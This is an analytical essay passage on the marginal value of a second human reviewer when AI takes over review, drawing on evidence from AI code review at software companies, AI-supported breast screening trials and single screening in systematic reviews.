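The team's main evidence is that between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. Both are good signs, but the number of reverts may still have risen. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, there would be 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 times as many reverts as before. Since Anthropic gives both figures only as "more than", the number of reverts could have risen or fallen.

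The share can also fall when no check has improved. In this invented example, the team merges the same 1,000 changes a month as before and adds 1,000 easy ones:

| | Merged | Reverted | Share reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| September, work like June's | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| September, added easy changes | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| September, total | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |

The share drops by 40%, although each type of change is as likely to fail as it was in June. The published figures combine all three risk tiers, so they can't rule this out. Revert rates for each tier would help, especially for the changes nobody approved.

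Reverts are also a narrow measure of harm, because they record an escaped error only if somebody discovered it and chose to undo the change. An engineer who finds a bug may instead "fix forward" by merging a repair, which adds to the number of merged requests and so lowers the revert share slightly. If the faulty feature sits behind a flag, the engineer can switch the feature off and leave the code in place. A team that starts using more flags may therefore report fewer reverts even if it writes as many bugs as before.

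Some faults take much longer than four months to find. Developers won't revert a change over a security hole they don't know about, and an attacker who finds it first has no reason to tell them. Code that works but is needlessly hard to maintain may never be reverted. An experienced human reviewer might be most useful for catching faults like these, so a low revert rate may not reflect the most important effects of removing human review.

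Even if the team had counted every fault, it couldn't attribute the improvement to using fewer human reviewers. Wang says the team also invested heavily in making mistakes quick and easy to undo, and it changed the model reviewer. @IT describes an internal pull request that went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair overnight. About 59% of the code that the reviewer kept flagging had been there since the first round, so the reviewer was missing faults on early passes and finding them a few at a time. New rules for repeat reviews raised the share of internal pull requests that passed after one round from 65% to 78%, and cut the share needing five or more rounds from 8.9% to 1.5%.

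Models, tests and release practice were all changing, so the figures fit two explanations. Human approval may have become useless, or removing it may have let through faults it would have caught, while other improvements hid the loss. The figures do make it unlikely that the process as a whole got much worse at preventing faults that people notice and revert.

The team watches the rates of reverts and incidents as a safeguard. If they rise, Wang writes, "we haven't saved human time, we've only moved it". This is a sensible check, because repairs can use up the time saved on review. But the rates don't measure harm to users, and they miss faults that nobody notices. The team has no circuit breaker, an automatic rule that would require more approvals when the rates rise. According to @IT, the engineers want one before they let more changes merge without a human reviewer.

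### Comments from a model reviewer

Anthropic was using models to review code well before it reduced human approval. Its March 2026 product announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, says that code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. With the model reviewer, 54% of pull requests received substantive comments, up from 16%. A review cost $15 to $25.

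The increase in comments suggests that people had been skimming, but not every comment prevents a failure. A comment may be wrong, or the author may ignore it. It may describe a real bug that the tests would have caught anyway, or one that would never have affected a user. Only comments that prevent failures nothing else would have stopped count towards the reviewer's marginal value.

The cost per prevented error depends on how many comments meet that test. Reviewing 100 requests costs 1,500 to 2,500 dollars and produces substantive comments on 38 more of them than before, or about 39 to 66 dollars for each additional request with comments. If review prevents an error in one in twenty of those 38 requests, which is a guess, each prevented error costs roughly 800 to 1,300 dollars. That would be cheap for most commercial software.

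The team has since begun collecting better information. @IT reports that the team records what people do with each of the model's comments, such as fixing the problem, calling the comment wrong or explaining that the behaviour is intentional. The team also tests the reviewer every day on past pull requests that caused incidents or had to be reverted. This test covers errors that really did escape, but only those that somebody later found.

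Vaughan (2026) reports in *The 80% Threshold* that Anthropic re-examined the bugs behind past production incidents and found that automated review would have caught about a third of them. Those bugs had escaped every check in use at the time, so a third is a rough estimate of the share of bugs missed by other checks that the model would catch.

Vaughan's conclusion that the other two-thirds needed human judgement doesn't follow, because any human reviewers who saw those changes missed the bugs too. To learn what people add, Anthropic would need to take bugs that people caught in review and measure how many the model misses. It can't find those bugs in past incidents, because a bug that a reviewer catches never causes an incident.

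### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed outside evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at an unnamed business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

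The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Human reviewers approved about half of all requests without comment throughout the period, so nearly all of the net loss was in reviews with comments. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, but a reviewer who comments has at least found something to discuss. If human review was catching faults, the company probably lost a larger share of those catches than the fall from 89% to 68% suggests.

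Yet the usual measures of quality hardly changed. The share of requests that people eventually merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts declined slightly. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out slower or less visible harms. They also point out that the merge rate is a poor measure of quality once automated review has changed the requirements for merging.

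The numbers of reverts and bug fixes are less reassuring than the rates. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, a developer produced 1.8 times as many pull requests overall as before adopting AI, 1.4 times as many reverts, and 2.6 times as many bug fixes. The increase in fixes could mean that developers were clearing up old problems, that AI tools were creating new ones, or only that the tools write clearer titles, since He and colleagues classified pull requests mainly by title. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix soon after merging AI-written code, but they were also more likely, by almost the same margin, to open a pull request for a new feature, so they seem simply to have been busier.

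Bug fixes also count toward the company's target, so a faulty change and its repair add two merged pull requests, while a correct change adds one. More careful review could therefore lower measured productivity by making repairs unnecessary.

Human review added substantial delay. In 2026, the slowest tenth of requests that received a written human comment took more than about 73 hours from the first saved change to the merge. For all merged requests, the corresponding figure peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell, largely because more changes bypassed this kind of review. The data showed no sign that the queue for commented reviews had returned to its earlier speed. Delay counts against review in the formula, so the company gained something by letting changes skip the queue. Whether that gain outweighed the loss depends on what the missing comments would have caught, which the company's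 data don't include.

An industry report cited in Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* has figures that look much worse. Incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, while merges with no review rose by 31.3%. Osmani, who also co-wrote the Claude Code team's post, warns that the companies publishing such data sell products to software teams. The rise in unreviewed merges is also too small to explain a more than threefold rise in incidents by itself, unless those changes had become much more likely to cause incidents.

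### Choosing the changes that skip review

Meta has run a system like the Claude Code team's risk tiers on a much larger scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, which reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. RADAR first excludes certain kinds of code, such as code subject to financial reporting rules. A statistical model then scores how likely a change is to cause an incident, and a language model reads the code. In most cases, a change that fails any of these checks goes to a person.

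At Meta, RADAR-reviewed changes had a third of the revert rate of other changes and one-fiftieth of the production incident rate. But Meta built RADAR to pick changes that were unlikely to cause trouble, so we'd expect a large difference even if the automatic review caught nothing. At one setting that Adams and colleagues describe, the risk score flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents, so a flagged change is more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. A fair test of the reviewer would compare similar low-risk changes, some reviewed by people and some by RADAR.

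Adams and colleagues say that their throughput figures don't measure the marginal value of the human reviews that RADAR replaced. They come closer in a footnote, where they report that experts examined all the incidents and, as far as the ambiguous wording allows one to tell, judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. If that's right, keeping human review would not have prevented any of the worst failures. But the company's own staff made this judgement after the event, and it covers only faults serious enough to count as incidents.

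RADAR also has some of the automatic brakes that the Claude Code team wants. Many of the AI-written changes come from runbooks, Meta's name for standard sets of instructions for jobs such as removing unused code. A runbook's changes can merge without a person only if the runbook has gone 60 days without a production incident and has had few reverts or human rejections. Meta also limits how many changes each runbook can merge in a day. If a runbook starts producing bad changes, these limits reduce how many merge before somebody notices.

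### Agents that review their own code

Agents now commonly review their own work, usually in addition to human review. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a November survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and so has an interest in its finding that review is a bottleneck.

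In the survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code that the same agents had written. But 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% worked in organisations that did both. In those organisations, self-review by an agent can cause more errors to be missed only if it makes the human reviewers less careful.

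Many of those human reviews may be shallow. When asked how well they understood the code, 58% of respondents said they understood its intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed the tests. Reviewers in that last group mostly repeat the automatic tests, so they probably catch almost nothing the tests miss.

The survey also found that 74% always or usually have a person verify what an AI review tool flags. If that person looks only at the flags, this is the agreement rule again, and it can only remove false alarms.

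Few of these organisations could tell whether removing a reviewer had let more defects reach production. Only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracked such defects, fewer than the 30% who said it tracked how much AI its developers used. Another 24% said it tracked no review measures at all.

### What reviewers learn from reading

The code review figures give almost no information about the other job of review, spreading knowledge. According to @IT, nobody on the Claude Code team has a complete picture of the program, and the team thinks nobody needs one. An engineer who wants to understand part of the code asks Claude, which explains the current code in a few minutes.

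Asking Claude about existing code has advantages over relying on colleagues' memories, which go out of date. But it mainly helps people who know they have something to ask. A reviewer who remembers why a colleague wrote an odd-looking piece of code may notice at once that a new change will break it. Someone who has never seen that code won't know to ask about it.

If people lose this knowledge, the remaining human stages could get worse. The engineers who approve high-risk changes may have learned the program partly by reading routine ones. Removing review from low-risk changes could then lead these engineers to miss more problems in high-risk ones, perhaps a year later, and nobody would connect the two. In the LeadDev survey, only 18% of respondents said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system. We can't tell from the survey whether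 AI caused this, since nobody asked the same question before these tools arrived.

Adams and colleagues looked for this loss at Meta by analysing who reviews whose work. They concluded that the trade-off is currently favourable because the changes RADAR handles are unlike those that people usually review, but that this may change as RADAR takes on more work. A tool that deletes unused code probably deprives people of little knowledge, whereas one that merges new features might deprive them of a good deal.

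### Extra approvals at Amazon

Amazon reportedly added human approvals in early 2026 after a series of outages, although it disputes much of the story. The first reports concerned an interruption at its cloud business, AWS, in December 2025. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relayed the Financial Times's account. The Stack quotes a senior employee who told the newspaper that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue "without intervention". Amazon replied that a person had caused the interruption by setting access controls incorrectly, and that it affected one service in one of its 39 regions.

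More serious trouble followed in March, when Amazon's retail website and shopping app went down for nearly six hours, according to the Financial Times report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The report said Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, had told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* quotes an internal briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes.

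Amazon denied this too. It told Fortune (2026) that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. In a separate statement, Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed its systems for letting one team's error spread too far.

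NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, described a broader rule, a 90-day "code safety reset" that covered 335 critical systems and required two reviews before a change went live. This report doesn't depend on what caused the outages. It is compatible with Amazon's denial if the rule applied to every change to those systems, whether or not the engineer had used AI.

The value of a reviewer depends less on whether AI caused an outage than on whether a second person would have prevented it. In the wiki case, a senior engineer who knew the page was out of date might well have spotted the bad advice. A model reviewer that consulted the same page would probably have agreed with the advice, so the page would have caused both the error and the failure to catch it. If the error spread because Amazon's systems gave one team too much reach, limiting that reach might help more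 than adding another approval.

The possible losses also help explain why Amazon would accept slower work. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* says an outage on March 2 reportedly led to about 120,000 lost orders. Even if engineers restore a shop's software within minutes, the shop loses sales to customers who have already bought the item elsewhere. Having two people read each change to the checkout system could be worth their pay even if they prevented only one such outage in several years.

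Amazon's reported rule requires two approvals, as does Anthropic's top tier, which covers the riskiest changes. The reports can't show how much the approvals helped, because Amazon reportedly introduced stricter documentation and automatic reliability checks in the same 90 days, and outages would probably have become less frequent anyway after an unusually bad month.

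## Replacing one of two radiologists in breast screening

The evidence from breast screening is much better than the evidence from the companies that cut back human code review, which had no comparison group. Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to have two radiologists read their mammograms (breast X-rays) or to have software decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist. They followed both groups for two years to count the cancers that appeared after a clear result.

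### Double reading and interval cancers

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. If both consider it normal, the woman gets a letter telling her so. If either sees something suspicious, two radiologists in Sweden usually discuss the case and decide whether to *recall* her, which means asking her back for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy. In the Swedish trial, about three in four women recalled after ordinary double reading did not have cancer.

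Either radiologist can send a case forward at the reading stage, so a cancer goes undetected there only if both miss it. Like the second step of Anthropic's classifier, the discussion that follows can only clear cases already sent forward, and it sometimes clears a real cancer.

Without AI, the second reader makes a large difference to how many cancers are found. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, which covers about 258,000 Danish mammograms from 2014 to 2018, reports that the first reader alone caught 63.7% of cancers, while the full process, with a second reader and arbitration of disagreements, caught 73.9%. *Specificity*, the share of women without cancer who are correctly cleared, stayed at about 98%. A programme like this one that went back to a single reader and changed nothing else could therefore expect to miss about one in seven of the cancers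 it now finds.

Nobody can count every escaped error in screening, because a missed tumour may cause no symptoms for years. The closest measure is the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one. This count includes some cancers that grew after the screen or didn't show up on it. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a copy of The Lancet's press release, cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20–30% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram. The count also leaves out some misses. If both readers overlook a slow-growing tumour and the next screen finds it, it is recorded only as a success for the later screen.

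### The MASAI trial

The Swedish trial, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), enrolled women at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those that scored 10 went to two. Only 7.2% scored 10, so more than nine in ten examinations had a single reader.

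The program also helped the remaining radiologists, who could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, it marked suspicious areas on the image. Radiologists were instructed to read the image first and turn the marks on at the end. They were also instructed to recall women in the riskiest 1% or so unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Radiologists still made every decision, and they recalled only 38.9% of that top group.

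Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The table combines them with the earlier counts.

| | AI group (one or two readers) | Control group (two readers, no AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
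| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Sensitivity* here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and screening found 29% more cancers with almost no increase in false alarms. The increases in detection and sensitivity were statistically significant, but the difference in interval cancers was not.

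### What "non-inferior" means

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new arrangement is no more than slightly worse than the old one. This is a reasonable test when the aim is to save labour. The researchers decided before the trial that the new arrangement would pass if the results ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above the rate under double reading.

The AI group's interval cancer rate was 0.88 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance that they could tolerate an increase of up to 20%, so the arrangement passed narrowly, with the upper end of the confidence interval just below 1.20. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would mean about 35 more interval cancers for every 100,000 women screened. Another process with different harms would need its own margin.

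The press release that ecancer republished makes the stronger claim that AI-supported screening reduces cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%. The trial didn't establish this. Its best single estimate is a ratio of 0.88, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the same uncertainty in absolute terms, from 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.28 more. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least as large as the one between 82 and 93 interval cancers would occur by chance about 41% of the time. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction at these rates, a trial would need roughly 580,000 women in each group, about eleven times as many as MASAI had.

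The same caution applies to comparisons of specific types of interval cancer. The press release cites 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes in the AI group (43 against 59). Chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons only as descriptions of the data.

### What took the place of the second reading

MASAI withdrew the second reading from lower-risk images, used AI to choose those images, and gave the remaining radiologists AI support, all at the same time. No group had one of these changes without the others. No group had a single reader without AI, and the Danish figures suggest that such a group would have done considerably worse than the control group. The trial therefore supports this particular replacement but provides no evidence that a programme can drop the second reader without a replacement. Gommers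 made a similar point in the press release, noting that at least one radiologist still has to read each mammogram.

Data from Norway help to explain why removing so many readings did so little harm. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports the AI scores, also from 1 to 10, of 949 cancers that radiologists had found by double reading. Of these, 880 scored 10 and would have kept both readers under MASAI's rule. The other 69 included 21 that only one of the two radiologists had flagged. Removing one reader at random for these 69 would have lost about half of the 21, or roughly 1% of all the cancers found. A second reader finds few additional cancers among low-scoring images because the AI gives most visible cancers a score of 10, which sends them to double reading.

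This estimate assumes that the remaining radiologist reads as carefully as before, even after seeing a low score. It also depends on the software version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of an AI model. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers and the newer one to 93.5%, so an update could leave fewer cancers with a single reader. For interval cancers, the figure was about 45% with either version.

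A different product, or the same product in a different clinic, may also need new settings. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of Google's system in England's National Health Service (NHS). In a simulation on past mammograms, replacing the second reader with AI raised detection by 17.7% and cut reading time by 32%. But when the researchers ran the system at 12 working sites, the images differed enough from the earlier ones that its threshold needed recalibrating. A programme that kept the old threshold might have sent radiologists far too many cases or too few.

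### What each reader adds

MASAI can't show how many cancers each reader would have found that the others missed, because no woman had her mammogram read both ways. An earlier trial, ScreenTrustCAD, was designed to measure this. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, in which two radiologists and an AI system independently read the mammograms of the same 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. If any of the three flagged a case, two radiologists discussed it with the AI's output in front of them and decided whether to recall the woman.

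Since every mammogram had all three readings, the researchers could calculate what each combination of readers would have found.

| Readers | Cancers found | Women recalled | Recalled women without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | 1,629 | 1,379 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 1,556 | 1,295 |
| AI alone | 246 | 861 | 615 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 | 1,716 | 1,447 |

Subtracting one row from another gives the unique catches. When the AI and one radiologist are already reading, a second radiologist adds 8 cancers (269 − 261) and 160 recalls, or 20 recalls per extra cancer. When two radiologists are already reading, the AI adds 19 cancers (269 − 250) and 87 recalls, or fewer than five per extra cancer.

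Replacing the second radiologist with AI therefore detects 19 cancers that the two radiologists missed, but misses 8 that only the second radiologist flagged. Dembrower and colleagues report the net result, 11 more cancers detected, as a 4% improvement. The population benefits, but those eight women would have received a clear result despite having cancer.

Finding those eight extra cancers may still justify keeping the second radiologist. If a reading takes one minute, the second radiologist spends about 930 hours on 55,581 mammograms, or 116 hours per extra cancer. The second reading also leads to 1,030 more discussions and the recall of 152 more healthy women. This still compares well with the coding agent's approval prompts, since an undetected cancer can kill someone. But a hospital short of radiologists might prevent more harm by having them spend those hours on something else, such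 as seeing patients with symptoms sooner. The count of eight is also imprecise, since chance variation alone would make it compatible with a long-run average anywhere from about 3 to 16.

The AI alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists and recalled about half as many women, but it missed 23 of the cancers found by combining its readings with those of both radiologists. It passed the trial's non-inferiority test, which allowed a 15% loss of detected cancers, or about 37 of the 250. Dembrower and colleagues chose that margin because earlier research had found a 15% difference in sensitivity between the best and worst quarters of radiologists, so the test accepts a drop in performance as large as that difference.

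The 19 cancers credited to the AI may be an underestimate. In the discussions, radiologists could see when only the AI had flagged a case. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that the radiologists were readier to dismiss these cases because they knew two colleagues had found nothing. They later reported in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* that, among recalled women, cancer was more common in those flagged by the AI than in those flagged by a radiologist. This fits their suspicion, but it would also happen if the AI's flags were more accurate.

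The counts exclude cancers that all three readers missed, because only recalled women could have a biopsy. Because all the women belonged to one group, the trial can't compare interval cancer rates between combinations. Lunit, which makes the AI system, helped fund the work.

### When readers can see the AI's marks

ScreenTrustCAD kept its first readings separate, whereas radiologists in MASAI could see the AI's output. Seeing this output can help them find a cancer they would have overlooked. It can also lead to *automation bias*, a tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it's wrong, which makes the two checks less independent.

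In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
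|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The problem is probably smaller in everyday screening, because deciding whether to recall someone is easier than picking the exact category. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every image, so the results don't show how they would have rated the same mammograms unaided.

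Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten NHS readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and then again with it six weeks later. Fourteen of the mammograms showed cancers that the AI had missed. The typical reader caught 71% of these without AI but only 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that the readers' eyes settled on slightly fewer points per second when the AI had missed the cancer.

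If the AI misses 14 cancers, a reader who catches 71% of them adds about ten detections, and one who catches 39% adds five or six. Estimating what a human reader adds from their performance without AI would therefore overstate it by nearly a factor of two. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only ten readers and 14 such cancers. AI misses were also far more common in the test set than they would be in ordinary screening.

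Having two radiologists doesn't necessarily solve the problem if both see the same AI output. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, ran the full process of two readings and a discussion on 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. When the radiologists repeated it with AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had found before and found 16 that they had missed. Wrong recalls fell from 124 to 53. The AI's threshold was suited to ordinary screening, and it led the radiologists to recall fewer women, both with and without cancer. With so many cancers in the set, this reduced the total number found. The net effect could be better in a real clinic, where cancer is much rarer.

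Other experiments have found that AI support makes readers more accurate. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports one in which radiologists using AI spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast. This change in attention could produce both results, because it helps when the AI has marked the cancer and does harm when the cancer is elsewhere. If the AI marks most cancers, readers can improve overall while becoming worse at catching the ones it misses.

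MASAI measured the overall effect under working conditions, and detection rose, so the benefits outweighed any automation bias. The total could still hide a loss on one type of cancer. The AI group had 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, compared with 40 in the control group. But that difference could easily be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues note that an earlier study did not support the idea that AI scores these cancers lower.

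In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane advises radiologists to read the images themselves before looking at the AI's reading. In the MASAI trial, radiologists saw the AI's marks only after their own reading, but they saw its risk scores beforehand. Hernström and colleagues accepted this partial loss of independence because they hoped that showing the scores first would make radiologists look harder at high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones.

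### Overdiagnosis

Some of the extra cancers that a better check finds would never have harmed the patient. Finding one of these is called *overdiagnosis*, and it can lead to surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry for no benefit. Because a pathologist has confirmed that the cells are cancerous, it counts as a correct detection rather than a false alarm in the figures for sensitivity and specificity, but it should count as a loss in a calculation of marginal value.

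MASAI's figures are consistent with some overdiagnosis. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers to begin with, yet after two years the AI group had 420 diagnoses and the control group 355. Chance may account for part of the gap. The rest must be cancers that screening found early in the AI group and would find at a later screen in the control group, or cancers that would never have caused harm.

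For the same reason, the rise in sensitivity is weaker evidence of benefit than it appears. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as many as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4% (338 of 431), compared with 73.8% in the control group. Extra detection alone therefore accounts for more than two-thirds of the rise.

Hernström and colleagues argue that most of the 76 additional cancers mattered. Of these, 53 were invasive and 23 were *in situ*, meaning they hadn't spread into surrounding tissue. Twelve of the in situ cancers were high-grade, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade ones, which are the most likely to be harmless. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, likewise describes the predominance of small, invasive tumours as a sign of real benefit.

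That evidence makes widespread overdiagnosis less likely, but we'd expect small tumours that haven't reached the lymph nodes under either explanation. The largest increase among the invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. The next round of screening should be more informative. If the AI group's extra cancers were found early, that group should have fewer cancers next time. If its total stays well above the control group's for years, overdiagnosis becomes the more likely explanation.

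### The British trial

The UK is now running a larger trial, EDITH, which plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), an entry in a register of clinical trials, enrolment was due to begin on May 1, 2026 and to continue until November 2028. Each clinic day falls at random into one of three groups:

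| Group | Who reads the mammogram |
|---|---|
| Control | Two people |
| AI as second reader | One person, then AI |
| AI triage | AI first, then one person if the risk is low or two if it is high |

Unlike MASAI, EDITH tests two ways of replacing a reading. In one group, AI is the second reader and checks for cancers that the person may have missed. In the triage group, people know the AI's result when they read, so their readings are not independent of it. If the two groups do equally well, this loss of independence may matter little in practice, although other differences between the groups will complicate the comparison. In every group, at least one person reads each mammogram and people make the final decisions.

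In the main analysis, the researchers will regard at least one extra cancer found per 1,000 women as a worthwhile improvement and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. MASAI's results, about 1.4 extra cancers and 1.5 extra recalls per 1,000, would meet both standards if they were repeated in Britain.

EDITH's researchers will do that analysis before they have the interval cancer figures, which require about three more years of follow-up. A screening programme that acts on the early results will know how many more cancers the AI finds, but not whether screening misses fewer.

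## Dropping the second screener in systematic reviews

Systematic reviews of the medical literature, like breast screening programmes, have traditionally relied on two readers, and some researchers now propose replacing one of them with a language model. Reviewers who overlook a study may never find out, whereas screening programmes learn about some of the cancers they missed when women later fall ill.

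A *systematic review* tries to gather every study that bears on a precise question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes. The reviewers often combine the results in a *meta-analysis*, a weighted average of the studies' findings. Before searching, they decide what kinds of studies qualify. They then search several databases with deliberately broad terms, which can return thousands of records. In the first round, called title and abstract screening, they read only each paper's title and summary and discard the papers that clearly don't qualify. They read the rest in full to make the final selection.

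Most organisations that set standards for systematic reviews recommend that two people screen each record independently, according to *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*. The aim is to avoid losing relevant studies, which is much worse than keeping irrelevant ones. If a screener wrongly keeps a paper, somebody will discard it after reading the full text. But reviewers don't normally go back through the discards, so they are unlikely to recover a paper that both screeners wrongly discarded, although they might still come across it in another paper's reference list.

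In *The value of a second reviewer for study selection in systematic reviews*, Stoll, Izadi and colleagues note that recommendations differ on when the second reviewer should take part. A reviewer who joins only for the full texts can't recover a paper that the first reviewer has already discarded.

### One screener compared with two

The best-known measurement comes from *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020). The researchers recruited 280 volunteers through an online platform run by Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews on health care. After a training exercise, the volunteers screened abstracts on either a drug topic or a public health topic. They made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts, about 12 for each, and the researchers compared these decisions with two published reviews.

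Sensitivity is the share of relevant studies kept, and specificity is the share of irrelevant studies discarded. The last column shows what two screeners would achieve if their mistakes were independent and a paper went forward whenever either screener kept it.

| | One screener | Two screeners | Two, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 86.6% (80.6–91.2%) | 97.5% (95.1–98.8%) | 98.2% |
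| Specificity (95% confidence interval) | 79.2% (77.4–80.9%) | 68.7% (66.4–71.0%) | 62.7% |
| Average number missed out of 40 relevant studies | 5.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

In a review with 40 relevant studies, the second screener therefore finds about 4.4 that the first one missed, or 81% of the first screener's misses. This is slightly below the 87% expected if the two screeners' misses were independent. Independence would also mean that the two screeners together find 98.2% of relevant studies, which is within the trial's confidence interval, so the trial can't rule it out. The screeners' errors overlapped far less than those of the two AI judges in Yang's study.

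If the search returned 5,000 records, two screeners would also keep about 520 more irrelevant papers than one, or roughly 120 for each additional relevant study. Teams can reduce that number by settling disagreements before they fetch the full texts. Using one screener also saves about 60% of the screening time. The saving is presumably more than half because there are no disagreements to settle.

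The trial's design limits what it can show about working pairs. Gartlehner and colleagues explain in a poster that they randomly assigned volunteers to a topic, not to screening alone or in pairs. The figures for two screeners therefore seem to combine decisions that people made separately. If screeners are less careful when they know a colleague will read the same abstract, real pairs would do worse than 97.5%.

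Experienced screeners may also miss fewer studies than volunteers. Waffenschmidt et al. (2019), in *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, examined 23 single screenings from four earlier evaluations, excluding evaluations that used students or people without screening experience. The median share of missed studies was 5%, but the range was 0 to 58%, so a team can't assume that its own single screener will miss few studies.

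### What a model has to catch

*Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* describes a model and a person as working "in parallel" when a record goes forward if either keeps it, and "in series" when both must keep it. Only the parallel arrangement does the second screener's job, because in series the model can't recover a record the person discarded.

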